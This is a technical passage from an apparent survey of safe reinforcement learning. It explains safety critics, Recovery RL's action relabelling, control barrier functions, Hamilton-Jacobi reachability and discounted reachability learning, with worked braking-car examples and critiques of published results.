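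The network and the planner depend on the same critic, so neither accounts for a danger that the critic has missed. But planning may be less sensitive to small errors. The network learns to output whichever action has the lowest score, even if that score is wrong, while the planner adds up scores from several states, so one wrong score matters less. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that this kind of robustness explains why planning worked much better in their block-lifting tasks.

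### Why Recovery RL records an action that never happened

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the agent has to decide which action to store in its data. Suppose that at 2.3 m the task policy proposes coasting and the recovery policy brakes. Storing "brake" to train the task policy is a serious mistake, even though the car did brake.

If the agent stores "brake", its data contain no record of what happens when the task policy proposes coasting at 2.3 m. The task critic, which estimates future reward, has to extrapolate the value of coasting there from other states. Its estimate may be too high, because coasting works well further away. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try the action, record a poor result and correct the estimate, but here the filter blocks the action. The task policy keeps proposing coasting, the recovery policy keeps braking, and the agent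 stores "brake" each time.

In the block-lifting task, the robot gets a reward of −1 at every step until it lifts the block. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan that needs 20 more steps is worth about −18. If the task critic estimates the value of a rejected action at −10, that action looks better than the plan, and no later data corrects the estimate. The task policy can keep proposing the action for the whole episode while the recovery policy, which has not learned to lift anything, controls the arm.

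Recovery RL therefore *relabels* the action, storing the task policy's proposal with the state and reward that followed. In the car example, it records that the task policy proposed coasting at 2.3 m and the car slowed down. This correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes coasting with the filter on, though not what coasting itself does. The task policy can learn from such records which proposals make progress. When Thananjeyan and colleagues turned relabelling off in the block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded.

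The safety critic has to learn from the executed actions. In the relabelled data, coasting at 2.3 m appears to end in a safe stop, so a critic trained on that data would gradually lower its score for coasting until the filter allowed it. Recovery RL therefore keeps two sets of records. It trains the task policy on the set with the proposed actions, and the critic and the recovery policy on the set with the executed actions.

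As a side effect, relabelling removes the task policy's incentive to learn to brake when the recovery policy's braking suits the task. The task policy may coast towards the wall and rely on the filter, in which case it would crash without the filter after training. SQRL's penalty counters this because it applies to every dangerous action the policy proposes, whether or not the agent executes it. The penalty probably also explains why SQRL can store executed actions without the same collapse.

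Relabelled records also go out of date because the critic and the recovery policy keep learning. A proposal that led to braking early in training may pass the filter later. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make the method hard to analyse. They argue informally that the task policy improves, assuming that the filter stays fixed after pretraining.

### Replacing an action with the nearest allowed one

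*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also separates pursuing reward from enforcing safety, but it stores the executed action. Its method, RLPD-GX, learns from both recorded data and new experience. If the task policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one. When the policy proposes coasting at 2.1 m, for example, the filter makes the car brake at about 3 m/s², while a good recovery policy would brake at 4 m/s². This minimal correction leaves the car about 4 mm to spare.

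Cai and colleagues train the task critic without relabelling by changing its target. The target for one step normally includes the estimated value of the next action, averaged over all the actions the policy might take, but RLPD-GX averages over only the allowed ones. Overestimating the value of coasting at 2.1 m therefore can't raise the estimated values of earlier states.

It can still affect the proposals made at 2.1 m, because the published policy update covers all actions, including forbidden ones. This is probably less harmful than in Recovery RL, because if the task policy keeps proposing a forbidden action, the agent keeps executing something close to it. In Recovery RL, a policy that doesn't take the task into account would take control.

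In RLPD-GX, the designer supplies a fixed rule that determines which actions are allowed, so the agent does not have to learn what is dangerous. The fixed rule also makes the method easier to analyse than Recovery RL, whose set of allowed actions changes as its critic learns. Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates of the kind RLPD-GX uses converge to the best values achievable with allowed actions. The proof takes the rule as given, so it applies even if the rule lets the agent enter doomed states.

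Cai and colleagues tested the method on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of new experience in each. Its mean normalised score, a measure of how well the agent plays, was 3.02. They report that this is 45 per cent above earlier methods that combine recorded and new data. They also report stronger safety and higher returns than representative safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Since the rule is given in advance, these results provide little evidence of how well a learned critic would do in its place. The meaning of "nearest" is also less obvious for joystick moves than for braking forces.

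### SQRL and conservative critics in simulation

The experiments with the three learned critics date from 2020 and 2021. Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks and trained all the methods they compared in the same two phases.

In the first task, the agent must reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. It can cross on a narrow bridge between them, where random disturbances may push it off, or take a longer way round. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1 per cent.

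The second task used a simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. With SQRL, it fell about 5 per cent of the time. With soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm without the safety critic, it fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the unconstrained learner tries unsafe policies, which end episodes early and cause large drops in reward.

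In the third task, a simulated five-fingered hand practised giving a cube quarter turns and then had to rotate it by an extra eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained learner earned more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues say the safety policy can be overly cautious in this task.

These failure rates cover only fine-tuning. Pretraining lasts as long by default, at 500,000 steps, and the agent is free to fail during it. The comparison between methods is reasonable because they all had the same pretraining. But a robot trained from scratch on real hardware would also go through the pretraining failures.

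Srinivasan and colleagues also varied ε on the lava task, with twice the usual disturbance. The agent walked round the pits at ε = 0.05 and went straight between them at ε = 0.2, so the threshold does control how much risk the agent accepts. They describe 0.2 as a maximum failure probability, but the score is discounted, so it understates the chance of failure over an episode. With γ = 0.65, as in this task, a 2.8 per cent risk at every step scores just under even the 0.05 threshold, but over a 30-step episode it gives a 57 per cent chance of falling.

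Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran each method on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds. In two of the tasks, an agent has to find its way past traps and fails once it has spent a total of 25 steps in them. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block across a table. It fails one task if the block topples and the other if the block leaves a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot has to walk without falling, starting from a controller that can already keep it standing.

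With a permitted failure rate of 3 per cent, the conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of the other methods, including an unconstrained learner. Lowering the permitted rate led to fewer failures and slower learning.

The comparison methods included constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected cost of each new policy, and an unconstrained learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure. The penalty may have been too small to make this learner a strong competitor. Thananjeyan and colleagues settled on values from 20 to 3,000 when they tuned a similar penalty for their own tasks, although the right size depends on the scale of the rewards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mention SQRL as concurrent work but did not include it in their main comparison, so we can't tell from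 their results whether SQRL or their own method restricts exploration better.

### How much better is Recovery RL?

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with six simulated tasks and ten runs of each method. Four of the tasks involve moving a point past obstacles or through a maze, and one of these four provides only camera images. The other two are versions of the block-lifting task, one with a moving obstacle.

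Their main measure is the ratio of successes to failures over the whole of training. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. To avoid dividing by zero, they add 1 to both counts:

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1).

This makes the measure extremely sensitive when failures are rare, as the following invented counts show.

| Successes | Failures | Ratio |
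|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 901 |
| 900 | 1 | 450.5 |
| 900 | 9 | 90.1 |
| 900 | 99 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent with 900 successes and no failures scores 901. One failure would halve that score, and nine would cut it to 90. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as an agent with 500 successes and 500 failures.

Averaging over runs adds to the problem. If nine runs have 9 failures each and the tenth has none, the average ratio is 171, almost twice the typical run's 90. This matters most in tasks such as Navigation 1, where Recovery RL almost never failed. A method that scores 20 times higher is not necessarily 20 times safer in practice.

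The separate counts support the claim that Recovery RL is better, but not the claimed size of its advantage. In every simulated task except the one with the moving obstacle, it succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often. It was among the safest methods in all six tasks, and any method that failed less often on a task also succeeded less often on it.

The comparison with SQRL is weaker than it looks. Thananjeyan and colleagues implemented SQRL themselves, combining a Lagrangian penalty with repeated draws from the task policy. Their version used the same critic as Recovery RL, pretrained on the same recorded data, which for the navigation tasks came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In the original SQRL, the critic learns from the agent's own practice on a related task. They also tuned γ and ε for Recovery RL and reused those values for the other methods.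 A threshold that works well when a trained recovery policy replaces rejected actions may work badly when the agent draws again from the task policy instead.

Sharing the critic is useful because it isolates the effect of how each method uses the scores. In the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle, however, the published values of γ and ε give a look-ahead of four steps for the penalty method and the model-free version of Recovery RL, but six steps for the model-based version (γ = 0.85, ε = 0.35). The model-based version clearly beat the earlier methods in this task, and the model-free version did not do nearly as well. Planning may be the reason, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest, but the critic's longer look-ahead could also have helped.

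There is better evidence for keeping reward and safety as separate goals. Methods that combine reward and danger in one objective need a weight for danger, and a poor choice leads to either too many failures or too little progress. For the Lagrangian method, the best starting weight ranged from 10 in the image maze to 5,000 in Navigation 1. In the block-lifting task, the combined methods' results changed considerably with this weight, while Recovery RL had relatively few failures over a range of ε as long as γ stayed fixed. Still, Thananjeyan and colleagues included a plain penalty for failing, which uses neither a safety critic nor recorded failures, for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity".

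Recovery RL was also tested on a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which is a research version of a surgical robot. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The robot is expensive and its arms are delicate, so failures can be costly. Recovery RL, here with a model-free recovery policy, achieved a ratio of task successes to constraint violations about 3 times better than the next best method, and was generally both safer and more successful. However, each method had only three runs, and Recovery RL was compared only with the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian penalty, not with SQRL or the plain failure penalty.

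## How is a safe set computed from a known model?

A designer who knows the car's equations of motion can find its safe set without crash data, because the condition v²/(2a) ≤ d follows from the physics of braking. Few systems have such a short formula, but control engineers have several ways to compute a safe set from the equations. These methods differ in how much of the maximal safe set they recover and in the condition they place on each action.

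### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the maximal safe set by computing the margin value of every state. The designer supplies the equations of motion, the limits on the actions and a function ℓ(s) that gives the distance to failure in state s and is negative inside the failure region. For the car, ℓ is d.

Let M(s) be the margin value. The smallest distance to failure over the whole future is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next step on, so

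M(s) = min( ℓ(s), max M(s′) ),

where the maximum is over all available actions and s′ is the state that follows. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the same recursion with the sign reversed. Unlike the safety critic's recursion, it has no γ. A crash eleven steps away lowers M as much as the same crash at the next step, so the look-ahead has no limit and the threshold is always zero.

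To solve the recursion, a program lays a grid over the state space, starts with M = ℓ at every grid point and applies the formula repeatedly. At 1 m and 4 m/s, M starts at 1. The first sweep lowers it to 0.62, because even with full braking the car will be 0.62 m from the wall one step later. The next two sweeps give 0.28 and −0.02, which reveals that the state is doomed. After ten sweeps M settles at −1, because the car needs ten steps to stop. (The calculation lets the car carry on through the wall, which is how a margin can be negative.)

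Stopping the sweeps early has the same effect as a short look-ahead. Yang and colleagues show this in a braking task with the same two state variables and a deceleration limit of 10 m/s². A controller that checked for collisions only a few steps ahead crashed from some states that were still safe. With a 10-step horizon, it avoided crashing from almost every state in the maximal safe set.

The result also depends on the starting values. M = −5 at every grid point satisfies the formula too, because −5 is less than any distance on the grid, so a program that started with those values would never change them. Starting from M = ℓ avoids this problem. Methods that learn the margin value from data add a discount factor instead, which leaves only one solution.

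For the car, a grid with points every 0.1 m up to 10 m and every 0.1 m/s up to 4 m/s has 4,141 points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of grid methods so far at six state variables.

### Planning for the worst disturbance

Equations of motion are never exact. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, therefore add a disturbance w that covers everything the equations leave out, such as wind or a badly estimated motor. They assume a bound on w and compute the margin for the worst value within it:

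M(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions of min over w of M(s′) ).

If an unexpected slope can accelerate the car towards the wall by up to 1 m/s², full braking is only guaranteed to slow it at 3 m/s², and M becomes d − v²/6. The margin at 2.5 m and 4 m/s then falls from 0.5 m to −0.17 m.

The same calculation handles other agents. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft's steering is the action and the other's is the disturbance. The method finds every state from which the second aircraft could force a violation whatever the first one does. This is pessimistic, but it requires no prediction of what the second aircraft will do.

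In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Once its solution stops changing over time, at every state either M equals ℓ or the best action against the worst disturbance keeps M constant. We can check this for the car without disturbances. If it brakes at b m/s², its margin d − v²/(2a) changes at the rate −v + vb/a. This rate is zero under full braking (b = a) and −v when the car coasts (b = 0), so coasting loses v metres of margin every second.

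Fisac and colleagues store M and the safest action for each grid point in look-up tables. Their filter allows any action from the task policy while M is above zero and applies the safest action when M reaches zero. This rule assumes that the filter can react instantly. A filter that works in steps has to check the margin of the next state instead, because one step of coasting can use up more margin than the car has left.

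### Control barrier functions

With a Hamilton-Jacobi filter, the car can coast until the last moment and then has to brake as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* can use the same safe set but makes the car brake earlier and more gently. It is a function B that is zero or more exactly on the set, and from every state in the set some action must satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −λB,

where λ is a positive constant. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) gives a more general form, in which any suitable increasing function of B can replace λB, but notes that the linear version is common in practice.

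At the edge of the set, B is zero and cannot decrease under the condition. Inside the set, B may decrease, but at a rate of at most λB, so it stays at or above B(0)·e^(−λt), which never reaches zero.

Take B = d − v²/(2a) for the car. From the rate of change above, the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − λB/v).

With λ = 2 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, the car may coast while it is at least 4 m away. It must brake at 2 m/s² or more when it is 3 m away, at 3 m/s² or more when it is 2.5 m away, and with full force when it is 2 m away. With λ = 10, it could coast until it was 2.4 m away, so a large λ brings the filter close to the Hamilton-Jacobi one.

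Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter then chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the car is 3 m away, the filter raises this to 2 m/s², but it leaves a proposal of 3 m/s² unchanged. For a robot with several motors, where the action consists of several numbers, the filter minimises the squared difference from the proposal. In many mechanical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is linear in the action. The search is then a *quadratic program*, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach with cars in mind, and combines the barrier condition with a second condition that drives the system towards its goal.

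Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter in their braking task, using the same safe set for both. With the barrier condition, the car started to slow down well before it reached the edge of the set, while with the Hamilton-Jacobi condition it behaved less cautiously. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers engineers a way to choose between these behaviours when they have a convex safe set but no function B. The method builds B from the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. A single parameter then sets how early the filter intervenes.

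### When no action meets the condition

The definition of a barrier function does not include a method for finding one. B = d does not work because its condition does not contain the action, which is also the problem with a safety index that leaves out speed. A condition that does contain the action can still require more than the car can do. If the designer believes that the car can brake at 5 m/s² when its real limit is 4 m/s², and uses B = d − v²/10, the condition at the edge of the set requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, so the quadratic program has no solution there.

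In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety conditions and motor limits. For systems with linear equations of motion and linear safety functions, they derive tests that show in advance where the program always has a solution. Such tests matter because the check is easy to skip. In their braking example, Yang and colleagues chose the counterpart of λ by experience and did not verify that their function is a valid barrier function.

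The filter can also leave the system safe but stuck. A robot that drives straight at the middle of a round obstacle may slow down and stop in front of it, because the closest allowed action never includes a turn. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and cases where the filtered system circles forever or drifts away without limit.

Cheng and colleagues brought barrier functions into reinforcement learning in 2019 with a method called RL-CBF. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a known approximate model that is linear in the action and learns the remaining error with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty, which is small near past data and large far from them. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal for which the predicted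 next state satisfies

B(s′) ≥ (1 − c) · B(s).

The constant c is the largest share of B that the system may lose in one step. With c = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set. With steps of 0.1 seconds, c = 0.2 corresponds roughly to λ = 2. The filter helps the agent learn by leaving fewer policies to explore. Its safety depends on the action entering the dynamics linearly and on the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates being accurate.

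### A safety index by hand

Liu and Tomizuka's safe set algorithm (2014) comes with a recipe for the function. Both of them are also co-authors of Yang and colleagues' paper, which restates it. The recipe starts from a function h that is positive in failure states and adds multiples of its time derivatives until the action affects the rate of change of the sum:

φ = h + k₁h′ + k₂h″ + …

For the car, h is −d. The first derivative of h is the speed v, which the brakes act on directly, so the safety index φ = k·v − d needs only one derivative.

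The recipe also requires all roots of 1 + k₁s + k₂s² + … = 0 to be negative real numbers. For the car, the only root is −1/k, so k must be positive. Then, if the controller holds φ at zero, the speed is always d/k, so the car approaches the wall ever more slowly without reaching it.

At each step, the controller must pick an action for which

φ(s′) ≤ max( φ(s) − η, 0 ).

If φ is positive, it has to fall by at least η or drop to zero. If φ is zero or negative, it must not become positive.

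With unlimited brakes, any positive k would do. With real brakes, some allowed action has to stop φ from rising wherever φ is zero. When the car brakes at b, φ changes at the rate v − k·b, so full braking gives v − k·a. This is zero or less at every speed only if

k ≥ top speed / a.

With a top speed of 4 m/s and a = 4 m/s², k has to be at least 1. Yang and colleagues quote a more general design rule that gives the same condition for this index. At k = 1, full braking at top speed only holds φ constant, so a controller that has to reduce φ at every speed needs a slightly larger k.

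This simple formula gives a much smaller safe set. With k = 1, the index requires 4 m of distance at 4 m/s, where 2 m would be enough, and 1 m at 1 m/s, where 12.5 cm would be enough. The agent can therefore hardly learn to park close to the wall at any useful speed. The required distances are this large because a car on the line d = v brakes fully only at top speed. At 1 m/s it brakes at just 1 m/s² and leaves most of its braking power unused.

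With a smaller k of 0.5, the controller can't always meet its own condition. The index then requires exactly 2 m at 4 m/s. Every state it classifies as safe is in fact safe, but at that distance and speed φ rises at 2 m/s even under full braking. The car still stops just in time if the controller brakes fully anyway, but the condition no longer guarantees that it will.

Yang and colleagues also tried an index that works better. It uses the square root of the distance, φ = k·v − √d, plus a small constant for numerical errors. Where this index is zero, √d equals k·v, and full braking changes φ at the rate 1/(2k) − k·a. This rate doesn't depend on speed, so k only has to be at least 1/√(2a), which is about 0.35 for the car. With the smallest such k, the index is zero where d = v²/(2a), which is the edge of the maximal safe set. The designer can only find this shape by knowing that stopping distance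 grows with the square of speed, and a robot with many joints may have no such simple law.

### When the braking figure is wrong

All these sets depend on the value of a. Suppose the designer computed the exact set with a = 4 m/s², but the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 4 m/s then takes 2.67 m, so at that speed the set wrongly includes every distance from 2 to 2.67 m. A Hamilton-Jacobi filter based on this set lets the car coast until it is 2 m from the wall. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

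| Speed | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Distance required by φ = v − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.17 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.67 m | 2 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.13 m | 1.50 m | 3 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.00 m | 2.67 m | 4 m |

The exact set is the best choice only when the model is also exact. With the weaker brakes, the wasteful linear index does better. If the car starts to brake fully at 4 m, it stops with 1.33 m to spare, although φ rises at first, which violates the index's condition. The barrier filter with λ = 2 also keeps the car safe, but only narrowly. If the car coasts at 4 m/s until the filter first intervenes, the braking that the condition requires peaks just below 3 m/s², which the weaker brakes can still deliver.

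A designer who doubts the brakes can include the error in the disturbance bound. With a bound of 1 m/s², the filter is safe with the weak brakes, but if the brakes are good, the agent loses 0.67 m of usable road at 4 m/s. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a difficult tradeoff. A wide bound shrinks the set in which the agent can learn, and a bound that is too narrow can invalidate the guarantee.

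They also prove that the bound does not have to be correct everywhere. For any m ≥ 0, the states with M ≥ m also form a safe set, and the safest action keeps the system inside it as long as the bound holds along the edge where M = m. Suppose there is ice only on the last half metre before the wall. Every moving car with M = 0.5 is still more than half a metre from the wall, so a filter that intervenes at M = 0.5 instead of M = 0 keeps the car off the ice. It is difficult to know for which values of m the bound holds along the edge.

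### Safe sets that grow with data

Measurements can narrow the disturbance bound. Fisac and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the difference between the motion they observe and the motion their equations predict. At each grid point, the bound is the Gaussian process's prediction of that difference, plus or minus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty. They choose the multiple so that the bound holds at that point with a set probability, such as 95 per cent, and then recompute the margin.

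Suppose the car's braking is estimated to fall 0.2 m/s² short of 4 m/s², with an initial standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 per cent bound allows for a shortfall of up to 1.18, so the car has to keep 2.84 m away at 4 m/s. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the required distance falls to 2.22 m. The agent can then explore states that were off limits before, without having had to crash first.

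Recomputing the margin can take seconds or minutes, so a faster check compares new measurements with the current bound in the meantime and switches to the safest action when confidence in the bound drops too low. Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Their safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed. In one experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed while learning to fly. When they switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed area. Without the faster check, the same disturbance could drive it into the ground.

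Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) also let a certified region grow as an agent learns. Zhao and colleagues write that their method assumes the designer knows which states are unacceptable, the dynamics change smoothly, and a safe policy is available at the start. The agent switches to a new policy only after confirming from data that it is safe.

In other problems the agent knows how it moves but not where the danger is. A planetary rover, for example, knows that a command to drive north takes it one cell north, but not how steep that cell is. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) used Gaussian processes to certify cells as safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain that this problem differs from ordinary safe optimisation because the agent cannot jump straight to a cell it has certified, so it also needs a safe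 route into and out of that cell.

The CoLSAFE-MDP algorithm replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each cell has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a limit. The agent starts in cells known to be safe, takes noisy measurements and is given a constant L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. If a certified cell's value is at least l, a cell at distance x has a value of at least l − L·x. The agent certifies the new cell if this lower bound is above the limit and the agent can reach the cell in one step from the certified set and return through cells that also pass the safety test.

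The agent also keeps an optimistic set of cells that might still turn out to be safe. To expand the certified set, it picks the certified cell with the most uncertain safety value among those bordering one of these cells, travels there through certified cells, and measures its safety. Once the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the certified set, the agent stops exploring for safety and looks for reward within that set.

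The settings from Murali and colleagues' test on a 20 × 20 grid show how cautious this is. With L = 0.08 and an average over cells up to one unit away, their formula gives an error bound of about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. The bound never falls below 0.08, because neighbouring cells can differ by that much. To certify a neighbouring cell after a hundred measurements, the agent therefore needs an estimate at least 0.18 above the limit. If the assumptions hold, the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe cell during the whole run is at least 95 per cent.

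Averaging is faster because each new measurement changes only a few running sums, while the time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. However, CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements to expand its safe set, which would matter more on a real rover than computing time.

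Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 states can't all be different cells on the map they describe, which has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe.

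## How are safety margins and safety indices learned from data?

Grid methods need equations of motion and a state with only a few variables. Without these, an agent can estimate the margin value from experience by replacing the grid with a neural network and the equations with recorded steps. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, the next state and ℓ(s), the distance to failure. ℓ(s) can change at every step, unlike the labels used to train a safety critic, which change only at a crash.

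Training a network with the grid recursion M(s) = min(ℓ(s), max M(s′)) can go wrong even in a case as simple as a parked car. In this method, the agent computes the right-hand side for each recorded step and adjusts the network towards it.

### Why the margin recursion needs a discount

A car parked 3 m from the wall can stay there forever, so its margin value is 3. Its next state is its current state, so the recursion becomes M = min(3, M), which every number up to 3 satisfies. The grid program avoids the wrong solutions by starting from M = ℓ. A network starts from random weights and makes errors during training. If its estimate for the parked car drops to −5, the training target also becomes −5, and more data from the parked car never correct it.

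This kind of training, where the target for one state contains the estimate for the next, is called *temporal-difference learning*. It is reliable when each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, because estimates of −5 and −4 for the parked car are still 1 apart after any number of updates.

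Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min( ℓ(s), max V(s′) ).

The maximum is again over actions, and a positive V means safe. Some later papers reverse the sign, but all numbers here use positive for safe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and the score is the current distance. Otherwise, the score is the smaller of the current distance and the best value available at the next step.

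For the parked car, V = 3 is now the only solution. If the estimate drops to −5, the next update with γ = 0.9 raises it to −4.2, and each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error.

The discount also makes dangerous states look safer than they are. Suppose a path has distances 3, 2 and −0.5, ending in failure. The last state scores −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the middle state scores 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (−0.5) = −0.25, and the first scores 0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · (−0.25) = +0.075, so the first state looks safe although failure is two steps away. With γ = 0.99, the middle state scores −0.475 and the first about −0.44, which is close to the true value of −0.5. For this path, the first state's score is correctly negative once γ exceeds about 0.914.

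The same thing happens to the car. At 4 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so V should be zero at 2 m. The table shows where V is actually zero if the car decides every 0.1 seconds and, as in the grid calculation, can drive through the wall.

| γ | Distance at which V is zero | Updates that halve an error, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.37 m | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1.92 m | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 m | 693 |

A car that starts to brake at 1.37 m hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. A larger γ fixes this but slows learning, because each update shrinks errors only by a factor of γ. The usual compromise is to start with a small γ and raise it towards 1 during training. Chen and colleagues ran a baseline that raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99.

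Raising the filter's threshold above zero would not work as an alternative, because the value at the true edge of the safe set varies with speed. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.63 when the car is moving at 4 m/s but only 0.02 at 1 m/s. A threshold high enough for the fast car would keep the slow one more than half a metre further from the wall than necessary.

To score actions, the network outputs Q(s, a) and uses the same formula, with max Q(s′, a′) in place of max V(s′). A filter then rejects any action with a negative score.

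The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists experiments with up to 18 state variables for the 2019 method, three times the practical limit for grids, and up to 112 for a later method that uses lidar, a laser distance sensor. Handling more variables does not solve the problem of safety early in training. In an emergency-braking example from Yang and colleagues, a policy trained for 50 steps under a reachability constraint still ended in failure, while after 10,000 steps it stayed within the constraint. An agent that explores behind a filter it is still learning therefore needs another way to stay safe during that early period.

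### Keeping the right sign at any discount

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the discounted recursion with scaling to more dimensions but calls its discounting ad hoc. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) also criticize earlier work, which they say either obtained a contraction by changing the meaning of the value or kept the meaning but provided no recursion to learn from.

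Their value multiplies each future distance by a discount and then takes the best case over actions. They develop it in continuous time for reaching a target, and note that the case of avoiding failure is analogous. In discrete steps, the recursion for avoiding failure becomes

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), γ · max V(s′) ).

Multiplying by a positive γ doesn't change a value's sign. On the path with distances 3, 2 and −0.5, the first state scores −0.5γ², which is −0.405 for γ = 0.9 and −0.125 even for γ = 0.5. γ therefore no longer has to approach 1 for the boundary to be correct, and the update is still a contraction.

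If the agent looks ahead without limit, the formula gives every safe state a score of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks a distance that stays positive forever towards zero. A car parked 3 m from the wall gets the same score as one about to stop with its bumper against it. Zhang and colleagues' dead-end critic also gives every safe state 0 and every doomed state a worse score. Their threshold can lie in the gap between the two, but with this formula the scores of doomed states approach 0 at the edge of the safe set. With γ = 0.9, V is only −0.035 for a car that is 10 cm too close to stop from 4 m/s, so a network has to be accurate to within a few centimetres to distinguish that car from a safe one.

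A finite look-ahead keeps the scores of safe states positive, though they shrink as the horizon grows. El-Hajj and colleagues report that in numerical experiments, the zero boundary of their value function matches the one from a Hamilton-Jacobi solver. This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a network can find the boundary from noisy data in a large state space. A large γ still helps there because it keeps the scores of doomed states away from zero.

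### Learning from several steps at once

Chen and colleagues attribute the main difficulty to one-step targets, which carry information about a failure back only one step per update, and each step relies on the network's own inaccurate estimates. An alternative is to use the smallest distance on the rest of the path as the target, but this requires complete episodes, and the targets vary a lot from one episode to the next.

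λ-Reachability mixes the two. For each recorded state it draws a random number of steps n, where the probability of going on for another step is λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the constant in the barrier condition.) The target is the smallest of the n distances recorded from that state on and, sometimes, the network's estimate for the state after them. The target includes this estimate with probability δⁿ and otherwise leaves it out.

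On the path with distances 3, 2 and −0.5, drawing n ≥ 3 immediately gives the first state its correct score of −0.5, whatever the network currently outputs. This happens 98 per cent of the time with λ = 0.99 and 25 per cent of the time with λ = 0.5.

Leaving out the estimate is what makes the update a contraction. The factor by which errors shrink is the average of δⁿ, which works out at

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

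With λ = δ = 0.99, the values that Chen and colleagues chose, each full update multiplies the error by at most about 0.5. The discounted recursion with γ = 0.99 needs 69 updates to guarantee the same reduction. But a target without the estimate does not account for failures after its n steps, so a small δ makes the values too optimistic. In one simulated task, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of doomed states that the network missed from 0.2 to 17.5 per cent.

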